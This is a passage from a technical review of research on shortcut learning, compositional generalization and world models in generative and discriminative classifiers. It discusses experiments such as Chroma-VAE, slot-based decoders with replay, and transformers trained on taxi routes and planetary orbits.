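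| Model | 3.3 million | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked model | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The model that learns p(x|y), with the label placed before the text, had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size. Labelling every comment harmless would give almost the same scores as the smallest model, so that model's worst-group accuracy of zero is not evidence of a demographic shortcut.

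Kasa and colleagues describe all their text experiments as uncontrolled, because BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture, size and pretraining. But the two versions of GPT-2 have the same architecture and differ mainly in where the label goes. At 120 million parameters, moving the label from the beginning to the end raised worst-group accuracy from 36.7 to 54.0 percent. The weakness appeared when the model classified by comparing the probability of the whole comment under each label, so learning to generate text did not itself cause it.

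### Confining the shortcut to part of an autoencoder

*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues) found a similar weakness in image classifiers. The researchers added a small blue square to 90 percent of the CelebA portraits of blond people and trained several classifiers to detect blond hair. They then tested the classifiers on portraits with the square on all blond people, on nobody, or on everyone who was not blond. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

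| Classifier | Square on blond people | No squares | Square on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative network | 99.8 | 90.9 | 4.5 |
| Autoencoder and classifier trained together | 99.7 | 89.5 | 4.7 |
| Autoencoder first, classifier afterwards | 99.6 | 91.5 | 9.9 |
| Generative classifier, p(x given y) | 93.5 | 61.2 | 4.0 |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6 | 91.8 | 87.2 |

The two ordinary autoencoder methods classify an image from its latent variables. To reconstruct a portrait, these variables have to encode both the hair and the square. But the classifier trained on them is still discriminative and can use the square, so a complete description of the image is not enough to prevent shortcut learning.

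The generative classifier compares p(x|y) for each label, as ABS does with digits, and it failed just as badly. Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers favour features that vary little within a class. Here the least variable feature was the spurious blue square, which looks the same in every portrait, while blond hair varies with lighting and hairstyle.

Chroma-VAE uses the simplicity of the shortcut to isolate it. Training has two stages:

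1. The latent variables are split into two parts, z1 and z2. The decoder reconstructs the image from both, but the classifier sees only z1. Because the shortcut predicts the label well and takes little information to describe, it ends up mostly in z1. Reconstruction forces z2 to describe most of the rest of the image.
2. The researchers discard this classifier, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on z2 alone.

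To check the separation, they kept one part of a portrait's description, z1 or z2, replaced the other with random numbers, and ran the decoder. Keeping z1 produced many different faces, all with the blue square, while keeping z2 produced faces much like the original, usually without the square.

In another test, classifiers had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers deliberately made 25 percent of the labels wrong and coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 90 percent of the time. Colour therefore predicted the label better than shape, which could give at most 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers reversed the link between colour and label, accuracy was 17.8 percent for a discriminative network, 13.2 percent for an ordinary autoencoder with a classifier, and 72.4 percent for Chroma-VAE.

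Chroma-VAE also improved worst-group accuracy on two harder tasks. In a version of the blond hair task in which gender predicted hair colour perfectly in training, it raised worst-group accuracy from 29.4 to 54.4 percent. Just Train Twice reached only 28.3 percent, because it depends on finding exceptions to the shortcut and there were none. On chest X-rays from two sources with very different rates of pneumonia, Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3 to 57.8 percent, but average accuracy fell from 85.0 to 59.9 percent. Yang and colleagues think average accuracy fell because the autoencoder modelled X-rays poorly, so z2 lacked useful details.

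The method depends on the shortcut being simpler than the core feature. If the core feature were simpler, z1 would capture it and the final classifier could not use it. Yang and colleagues also note that some shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, take a lot of information to describe. They suggest choosing the size of z1 by looking at partial reconstructions, which requires someone who already knows the shortcut to check whether z1 captured it.

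### Why the studies disagree

The difference between text and images can't explain the conflict, although Kasa and colleagues point out that most evidence in favour of generative classifiers comes from images. The Chroma-VAE paper found the weakness in images, and Li and colleagues found an advantage on CivilComments, which is text. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) also found that generative text classifiers did much better than discriminative ones when the data distribution changed.

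Pretraining can't explain it either, because Li and colleagues trained their text classifiers from scratch, and the label-first GPT-2 did worse than BERT both with and without pretraining.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the reliability of the core feature matters. When they increased only this feature's variance, LDA went from doing better than logistic regression to doing worse. The results for coloured digits fit this pattern, since shape was less reliable than colour, but the results for MADE do not, because a more reliable core feature hardly helped it.

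The studies also report opposite effects of noise, but they changed the noise in different ways. Li and colleagues made a fixed number of noise features more variable, which helped the generative classifier relative to the discriminative one. Kasa and colleagues increased the number of noise features from 2 to 64, which hurt MADE. Small errors in a density estimate can add up across features. Suppose MADE's estimates of a noise feature's mean differ between the two labels by 0.3 standard deviations. Each such feature then shifts the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at random by about 0.3, and 64 of them together shift it by about 0.3 × √64 = 2.4. By comparison, a shortcut that is right 90 percent of the time shifts it by 2.2 in an exact model. Such errors could explain MADE's collapse, but neither study tested both kinds of classifier on both kinds of noise.

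In one experiment in *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity to noise rather than reliance on shortcuts. They replaced random words in texts and measured what share they had to replace to lower a model's score by 10 percent. For their largest models, the share was 28.9 percent for a label-first language model, 32.2 percent for a discriminative one and 35.6 percent for a text diffusion model. Sensitivity to this kind of noise thus depends on the type of generative model.

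Kasa and colleagues suggest that LDA had an unfair advantage in the linear example because it calculates its solution directly from means and variances, while logistic regression uses gradient descent. This may explain some of LDA's lead, but not the results of Li and colleagues' diffusion and language models, which also learn by gradient descent. An easy test would be to fit LDA to MADE's training data, since LDA has the form that a well-trained MADE should reach, but neither study reports doing this.

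The quality of the density estimate seems the most likely explanation for much of the conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model's accuracy on CelebA rose as it predicted held-out images better, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell when overfitting made those predictions worse. On CivilComments, the label-first GPT-2 trailed BERT by 38 points at the smallest size, 16 at the middle size and 5.5 at the largest. This evidence is correlational, since a larger model differs in more than its density estimate. A better likelihood also doesn't guarantee better classification. Fetaya and colleagues added a training term that made their model's likelihoods worse but its labels much more accurate.

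The results on CivilComments remain the hardest to reconcile, because both groups compared label-first and label-last language models and got opposite results:

| Worst-group accuracy | Label first | Label last |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 61.4 | 35.4 |
| Kasa and colleagues, 120.4 million parameters | 36.7 | 54.0 |

Part of the difference may come from how readily each model labels a comment toxic. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) argues that the main imbalance across the benchmark's 16 groups is the scarcity of toxic comments, not a shortcut within each class, so the threshold for labeling a comment toxic could matter a great deal. For example, if a comment is five times as probable under "toxic" as under "harmless", a model that treats the two labels as equally common gives "toxic" a probability of 83 percent,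 while a model that uses their true shares gives it 39 percent.

Li and colleagues' label-first model had an overall accuracy of 79.8 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for Kasa and colleagues' model. We would expect this gap if Li and colleagues' model labelled many more comments toxic. Both groups say their text classifiers treat the labels as equally common, so the difference may come from how they selected their models. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which gives toxic comments half the total weight. Kasa and colleagues used a score that weights each class by its size, which gives toxic comments only about a ninth.

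But a different threshold can't easily explain the label-last results. Both label-last models had an overall accuracy of about 92 percent, yet their worst-group accuracies differed by almost 19 percentage points. The models also differed in size and training procedure. Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed for their text experiments, so some of the difference could be chance.

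## Object slots and unseen combinations

Suppose that each pixel of an image is the sum of two values, one that depends only on the object and one that depends only on the background. Write f(i, j) for the image of object i on background j. Three of the four combinations of two objects and two backgrounds then determine the fourth:

f(2, 2) = f(2, 1) + f(1, 2) − f(1, 1)

Here is an example with invented numbers and images of only three pixels:

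| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin on snow | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Camel in the desert | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Camel on snow | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Penguin in the desert | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The last row is the sum of the first two minus the third. A decoder that adds an object term to a background term and reproduces the first three images must also produce the last one.

An encoder trained on the same three images could return anything for the fourth. For example, it could fit them by answering "penguin" whenever pixels 1 and 3 add up to more than 12. The sum is 14 for the penguin on snow, and 6 and 11 for the two camels. But it is 9 for the penguin in the desert, so the rule misclassifies it as a camel. A rule based on pixel 1 alone would get all four images right, but the three training images give no reason to prefer it. Requiring the encoder to be additive wouldn't help, because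 the failing rule is already a sum of pixels.

Brady and colleagues develop this asymmetry into a general argument that generative models have an advantage in compositional generalization.

### Conditions on decoders and encoders

In their theory, a generator f turns a set of slots z_1, ..., z_K into an image. Each slot is a short list of numbers that describes one concept, such as the penguin or the desert. The generator must be smooth and reversible, and it must have the form

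f(z) = f_1(z_1) + ... + f_K(z_K) + interaction terms

The interaction terms are products of numbers from different slots, up to a fixed degree, each multiplied by a constant. In the simplest case there are none, and the cross-derivative between any two different slots k and l is zero:

∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l = 0

This means changing the animal alters the picture by the same amount whatever the background. Designers can build the condition into a decoder by giving each slot its own network and adding up the outputs. They can also penalize large cross-derivatives during training. An earlier theorem guarantees that two generators of the permitted form that agree on the training combinations also agree on every new combination of the same slot values. So a decoder of this form that fits the training images also draws unseen combinations correctly.

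Interaction terms make the problem harder. If the generator includes a term c × z_1 × z_2, and each z takes the values 1 and 2, the true fourth image (z_1 = z_2 = 2) differs from the simple formula by 4c − 2c − 2c + c = c. The model then has to learn c from other combinations.

The matching condition on an encoder is much harder to impose because real images have far more pixel values than the generator has latent variables. If the two numbers were equal, the inverse of an additive generator would satisfy a similar equation everywhere, and designers could enforce it. Instead, the images that a generator can produce form a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and the encoder's condition applies only along that surface. To enforce the condition for new combinations, designers would need to know the surface's direction at those points, and so what the unseen images look like.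 In the three-pixel example, we can reject the bad rule only because we know that the penguin in the desert is (5, 2, 4).

Brady and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latent variables, an encoder's first and second derivatives at any one image can take almost any values and still match those of the inverse of some permitted generator. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, enough for 53 latent variables. Based on a count of equations, they expect the result to hold for many more latent variables.

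They also considered whether a suitable encoder architecture could supply the condition. Suppose a family of encoders contains the inverse of every additive generator, along with the sum of any two of its members. For example, the generator x_1 = z_1 + z_2², x_2 = z_2 has the inverse z_1 = x_1 − x_2², z_2 = x_2, and a mirrored generator has the inverse z_1 = −x_1 − x_2², z_2 = −x_2. Adding the two inverses gives −2x_2² and 0, which isn't the inverse of any generator. Sums like this let the family approximate any continuous function, at least when there are as many pixels as latent variables, so the family has no bias towards encoders that generalize. But a family of ordinary networks of a fixed size doesn't contain every sum of its members, so the proof doesn't rule out a well-designed encoder.

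The theory also doesn't imply that encoders must fail, because training may happen to find one that generalizes. The problem is easier when each pixel depends on only one slot, as when two animals never overlap, because the inverse then has a simpler structure.

### Search and replay

Even if a decoder draws unseen combinations correctly, recognizing them requires inverting the decoder. An encoder trained alongside it does this for familiar combinations. Brady and colleagues tried two methods for new ones.

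Search adjusts the slots of each new image x by gradient descent until the decoder f̂ reproduces it:

z* = the z that minimizes ‖x − f̂(z)‖²

The search starts from the encoder's guess. It is a practical version of the program that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, which tries every possible cause. The search also favours slots that the label classifier can label confidently, so it uses some information from labelled training images as well as the decoder.

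During training, replay takes slots from different images, such as the penguin from a snow scene and the desert from a camel scene, and has the decoder render them as one image. The encoder learns to recover the slots from that image, and so acquires the decoder's structural assumptions through examples. After this training, the encoder can interpret a new combination in a single pass, without a decoder.

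A search of 750 steps takes around five seconds per image, at about 215 milliseconds per step for 32 images. Replay took roughly 43 minutes of training in total (15,000 steps of about 170 milliseconds each) and adds no time per new image.

### Tests on synthetic animals

For their experiments, Brady and colleagues used PUG, a collection of realistic computer-generated scenes with one or two animals. It has 32 kinds of animal, 10 backgrounds and 5 textures, including grass and stone. They chose synthetic images because a strict test requires knowing every element of every picture, which nobody does for ordinary photographs. They divided the images in three ways:

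| New combinations in the test | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 11,520 | 32,000 |
| Animal and texture | 27,520 | 16,000 |
| Two animals | 21,760 | 21,760 |

All the encoders were almost perfect on familiar combinations. The next table shows how much some of them differed on new animal-background pairs.

| System | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
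| Encoder trained on labels | 99.8–100% | under 1% |
| Encoder trained with a decoder, without replay | about 99.8% | 7.9% |
| Replay with a flexible decoder | 99.8% | 78.5% |
| Replay with a constrained decoder | 99.9% | 83.4% |

An encoder can score below 1 percent and still recognize part of each image. If an image counts as correct only when every label is right, an encoder that identifies the penguin but always labels the background as snow scores zero.

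New textures were easier than new backgrounds, and encoders trained from scratch on labels got 53 to 65 percent correct. The texture test left more images for training, 63 percent of the collection compared with 26 percent for backgrounds, which may explain part of the difference. New pairs of animals were easy for every encoder, as the theory suggests, because the animals never overlap.

Adding search to replay improved accuracy further. Search also helped with new textures, but replay could not, because a single slot holds both the animal and its texture, and exchanging slots can't separate them. The theorem about recombining slots therefore does not explain why search helped with textures.

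These results separate the effects of the three ingredients better than most earlier comparisons. Generative training alone achieved little, since an encoder trained with a decoder reached only 7.9 percent before replay. The explicit constraint on the decoder added only about five points. The exact constraint requires too much computation for large models, so the researchers approximated it by penalizing pixels that depend on more than one slot. The flexible decoder had no such penalty but still used slots, and replay worked nearly as well with it.

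The slots probably matter more. Brady and colleagues trained an autoencoder that encoded each whole scene as a single list of numbers. Before search, it was about as accurate on new combinations as the slot-based model, but search improved the slot-based model much more. However, one model was a convolutional network and the other a transformer, so slots may not account for the entire difference.

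Replay also provides the kind of training images that the ordinary encoders lacked. The comparison doesn't show how well an encoder trained on labels would do with the same generated images. If it did equally well, the advantage would come more from the decoder's ability to generate suitable data than from how the encoder learned from that data.

Pretraining on many more images also improved the encoders. Encoders that started from models pretrained on ImageNet still did badly on new backgrounds, but those built on DINOv2 or SigLIP2, a recent CLIP-type model, did much better. Brady and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining starts encoders near solutions that generalize. The pretrained models also differ in architecture and training method, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of scale. As with the unusual photographs in OOD-CV, models pretrained on web images may already have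 seen some of the test combinations.

The theory's assumptions fit some real scenes poorly. Objects usually hide the background instead of adding to it. At a pixel covered by the penguin, the formula for the fourth image would give the penguin's value plus the desert's minus the snow's, but the correct value is the penguin's alone. Interaction terms can represent some effects of this kind, but perhaps not complex shadows or reflections. If one object completely hides another, the generator is no longer reversible, so no method can recover the hidden object from the image alone.

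### Recombining shape, texture and background

An older method deals with occlusion directly, by cutting out an object and pasting it onto a background. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, divided an image generator into three networks. One produces a mask m that marks the object's shape, another produces a texture t, and the third produces a background b. A fixed formula combines them at each pixel:

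x = m × t + (1 − m) × b

Where m is 1, the image shows the texture, and where m is 0, it shows the background. During training, all three networks receive the same label. Afterwards, each can receive a different label, which produces images such as a hyena dog with the texture of a school bus. ImageNet's 1,000 labels allow a billion combinations. A classifier trained on these images to predict the shape's label learns to ignore texture and background.

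The clearest experiment used three versions of MNIST in which colours or textures matched the digit in training but were random in testing. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy.

| Training images | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Animal-like textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Original and recombined images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

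The ordinary generated images came from a generator without separate parts, which reproduced the link between colour and digit. They hardly helped, so the improvement came from the recombination rather than from more images. Two other methods for avoiding spurious features reached at most 81.8, 78.9 and 76.8 percent on the three versions. One of them needed training data from five environments in which the spurious feature varied in strength.

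The results on ImageNet were more modest. Sauer and Geiger trained a ResNet-50 with three outputs, one each for shape, texture and background. The shape output had a shape bias of 55 percent, compared with 21 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The combined classifier's accuracy was 74.0 percent, about two points below the ordinary network's.

They measured reliance on backgrounds by comparing accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds typical of their class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random ones. The ordinary network scored 86.2 and 78.9 percent, a gap of 7.3 points. The network trained with recombined images scored 83.4 and 80.1 percent, a gap of 3.3 points. But 2.8 points of that four-point reduction came from lower accuracy on typical backgrounds, and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones.

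Much of the structure came from people or from other models. The researchers chose to divide each image into one object's shape, its texture and a background. For ImageNet, they started with BigGAN, a large pretrained image generator, and a network already trained to outline prominent objects. They note that their division doesn't work for scenes with several objects or for many medical images, which lack a clear foreground. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) adds that the design doesn't extend to cases where the number of underlying factors is unknown.

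The 2023 survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* also criticizes the method's computing demands. The criticism applies mainly to training BigGAN, which took up to 48 hours on 512 processor cores. Starting from a trained BigGAN, Sauer and Geiger needed less than 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

### Slots when an object or scene changes

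Most research on slots is about models that learn to separate objects without labels. A common component is Slot Attention, in which the slots compete over several rounds to represent each part of the image. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested it and three other slot-based designs on five datasets of simple synthetic scenes. They then trained small networks to predict each object's properties from its slot.

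When one object had a new colour, shape or texture, predictions for the other objects stayed about as accurate as before, but predictions for the changed object were often much worse. Retraining the small networks on the changed scenes did not help much, so the slots themselves had probably lost information. Slots can thus prevent an unfamiliar object from disturbing the description of its neighbours, but they don't ensure a good description of that object. The theory of Brady and colleagues doesn't guarantee one either, since it covers new combinations of familiar slot values, not new colours or shapes.

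Changes to the whole scene had less predictable effects. A grey square covering part of the image only slightly reduced the models' ability to separate objects, while cropping and enlarging the image often reduced it a lot. Predictions of the objects' properties became less accurate in both cases.

Dittadi and colleagues also trained ordinary variational autoencoders, which have no slots. The objects' properties were generally harder to read from these models' descriptions of a scene, though sometimes only slightly. In all five collections the properties varied independently, so the study contains no spurious correlations and can't show whether slots reduce shortcut learning.

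### Slots compared with large pretrained encoders

Recent slot models often build on a large pretrained encoder instead of starting from pixels. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding slots to DINOv2 improves its handling of new combinations. Their slot model compresses the 256 vectors DINOv2 produces for an image into seven slots, and learns by reconstructing those vectors from the slots.

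They generated scenes in three synthetic worlds. One of these, CLEVRTex, has 192 possible objects, defined by shape, size and material. They reserved 20 percent of the objects for testing and trained on progressively smaller selections of the rest, labelled easy, medium and hard. A transformer with either two or five layers then answered questions about the scenes, using either DINOv2's full description or the slots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about scenes made of unseen combinations.

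| World and difficulty | DINOv2, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | DINOv2, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
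| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalize better when data, diversity or computing power is limited. When the two-layer transformer answered the questions, slots did better in eight of the nine cases, but their lead exceeded two points only on CLEVRTex. With five layers, they led in three cases, and by at most 0.4 points on the hard versions. So the advantage largely disappeared once the transformer was big enough to extract the same information from DINOv2's full description.

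The slots preserve information that cruder compression loses. When the researchers instead summarized DINOv2's description by grouping similar vectors into seven clusters, accuracy with the five-layer transformer fell by up to 33 points. But the slot model, unlike plain DINOv2, was also trained on unlabelled images from each world, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with the scenes.

Some of the errors did not come from vision. Kapl and colleagues also gave the transformer a list of the true properties of every visible object. It then answered questions about familiar combinations almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations still dropped considerably when training covered fewer objects. Even perfect slots therefore don't guarantee compositional generalization, because the network that uses them can learn its own shortcuts.

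These slot models also use neither search nor replay. They train with a decoder, but an encoder alone fills the slots for each new image. Brady and colleagues argue that nothing ensures such an encoder will fill the slots correctly for unseen combinations, so the small gains are weak evidence of what inverting the decoder might achieve.

Structure may still reduce how much pretraining a model needs. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) describes a slot model trained from scratch on 118,000 or 241,000 everyday photographs. It performed about as well as slot models built on DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million images, roughly 600 times as many as the larger set. The paper compares the model only with other slot models, not with DINOv2 used directly.

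### Separating objects with segmentation models

Another way to separate objects is to cut them out of the image. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that segmentation models, which learn from images with objects already outlined, have made slots largely unnecessary for finding objects. They scored how closely each model's outlines matched the true ones, from 0 to 100, on synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects. The best slot model scored 29.9. The segmentation model HQES, trained on 151,000 images, scored 63.8, and the larger Segment Anything scored 69.7. Neither segmentation model had trained on scenes of this kind.

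Rubinstein and colleagues then used the outlines to counter misleading backgrounds. Their method cuts out each object, typically places it on plain grey, and uses an ordinary pretrained classifier to label the cut-out that seems to show the main object. On a set of images with misleading backgrounds, accuracy was 78.5 percent with outlines from HQES and 71.5 percent with those from a slot model. On some easier tests, it was close to 100 percent. The method needs no decoder or generative training and assumes only that the label belongs to an object rather than its surroundings.

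Choosing the right cut-out remains difficult. The researchers use two selection rules. One is based on how uncertain several classifiers are about each cut-out. The other picks the cut-out that makes the classifier most confident in the true label. Because the true label isn't available in practice, they use this second rule to measure the quality of the cut-outs. It also makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, since it gives the classifier several chances to find the right answer. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle, both cut-outs may be perfect, but the outlines don't determine which object the label describes.

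## Predictive models that miss the underlying laws

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be next month. Newton's law of gravity produces the same orbits and also applies to tides and falling apples. Similarly, a generative model that predicts a sequence well may have learned the law behind it or only patterns that hold in its training data. To find out which, researchers train models on sequences whose source they know completely, such as a street map or a physics simulator.

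### A street map learned from taxi rides

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences that list the start, the destination and then each direction taken. They trained transformers to predict the next direction on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and random walks. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

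For new pairs of start and destination, the models gave valid directions 96 to 99 percent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97 percent of cases. The models also passed two standard tests. Their preferred next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection. (A probe is a simple model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations.)

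However, predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. Suppose two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns.

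Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations in two ways:

- The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations for both.
- The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations, and finds the shortest continuations that are legal in one but not in the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the model recognizes, and precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are real.

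| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first two models have low recall partly because of their training. A turn away from the destination is legal but never occurs on a shortest route, so these models can be expected to reject it. Their training is a weaker explanation for the compression scores, because the best way to continue doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection.

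The researchers also reconstructed a map from routes generated by the random-walk model. It contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. Occasional errors can't explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

In practice, the shortest-route model handled detours badly. When the researchers gave each turn a 10 percent chance of being replaced with a random legal one, it completed only 8 percent of its routes validly. The random-walk model completed 97 percent even when they replaced half of its turns. It had seen about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route model, but the variety of those routes probably mattered too. The model trained with simulated traffic had as many parameters as the random-walk model (1.5 billion) and saw a third as many routes, but did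 no better than the shortest-route model. In the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games also passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In the same group's next study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in new systems.

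The inductive bias probe tests how a model extrapolates from a few examples. The researchers created 100 small datasets, each containing 100 points on orbits. Each point was labelled with a number calculated from the planet's true state (its mass, relative position and relative velocity). They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. If the transformer had organized orbits by physical state, each copy should give similar answers for planets in similar states. An "oracle" model that receives the true states shows how similar the answers should be. The copies often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

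A more direct test used Newton's law itself:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1 percent of the points on our solar system's orbits, the transformer predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), with no dependence on distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

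The oracle had an advantage, though, because it received the masses. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer couldn't infer that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing two true forces from each test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths, but the resulting formula was still wrong.

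Their experiments with Othello suggest that such models instead learn just enough about the board to identify legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training to predict moves rewards a model for identifying legal moves, which it can often do without tracking the whole board. Relying on this partial information is a shortcut in the same sense as detecting cows by their pasture.

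But pretraining did teach the Othello models a good deal about the board. A transformer pretrained on moves learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the same network without pretraining. A model can therefore score poorly on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something about the state of the world.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

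*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of its design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started training with unrelated internal representations for neighbouring bins. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86 (1 would be perfect). Without accurate positions, the model could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

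Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to them in training so that small prediction errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions it could see. For a short time step Δt, the laws of motion give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Probes found the quantities that each method needs:

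| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer with the longer context made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian model. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would generalize better to very unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

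Their fix also depends on simulations in which the sun's pull at a given distance was always the same, so two positions determined the rest of the orbit. In the 2025 study the suns had different masses, which can't be inferred from two positions. A probe can show that a network encodes the force, but not that the network could use it in a new task. In the taxi study, probes located the current intersection well in models whose maps were incoherent.

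### Simulated collisions on video

Video generators face a harder problem, since they must extract positions and speeds from pixels. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on simple simulated videos that showed either a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. Each model saw three frames and generated the rest. A program measured the balls' velocities in the generated video and compared them with the simulator's.

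A physical law holds at any speed. For example, two equal balls that collide head-on without losing energy exchange velocities whether they move slowly or fast. Kang and colleagues therefore tested the models on speeds and sizes both inside and outside the training range. For the ball at constant speed, the best model's average error was 0.012 inside the range, close to the measurement error of 0.010, and 0.427 outside it. In all three scenarios, including collisions, errors were at least about ten times higher outside the range. Increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the model from 22 to 310 million parameters reduced errors inside the range but not outside it.

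The models could interpolate between familiar cases but not extrapolate beyond them. When Kang and colleagues left out some combinations of the two balls' speeds, the models still predicted collisions at those combinations accurately, as long as the training data surrounded the gap.

New combinations of objects gave more encouraging results. In these videos, four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and balls, fell and collided with a red ball. Of the 70 possible combinations, the researchers kept 10 for testing. People judged which of the generated videos looked physically wrong:

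| Model | Combinations in training | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Each added combination also brought 100,000 more videos, so the table can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that variety matters more, at least for image generators trained on simple synthetic pictures. Their models also extrapolated poorly, with accuracy on size and position declining within a few pixels of the training range.

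Kang and colleagues conclude that their models imitate the most similar training video rather than apply a law. In one experiment, all the training balls moved fast, some to the left and some to the right. When the first frames showed a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse direction, as if it had matched the ball to a video of one moving left.

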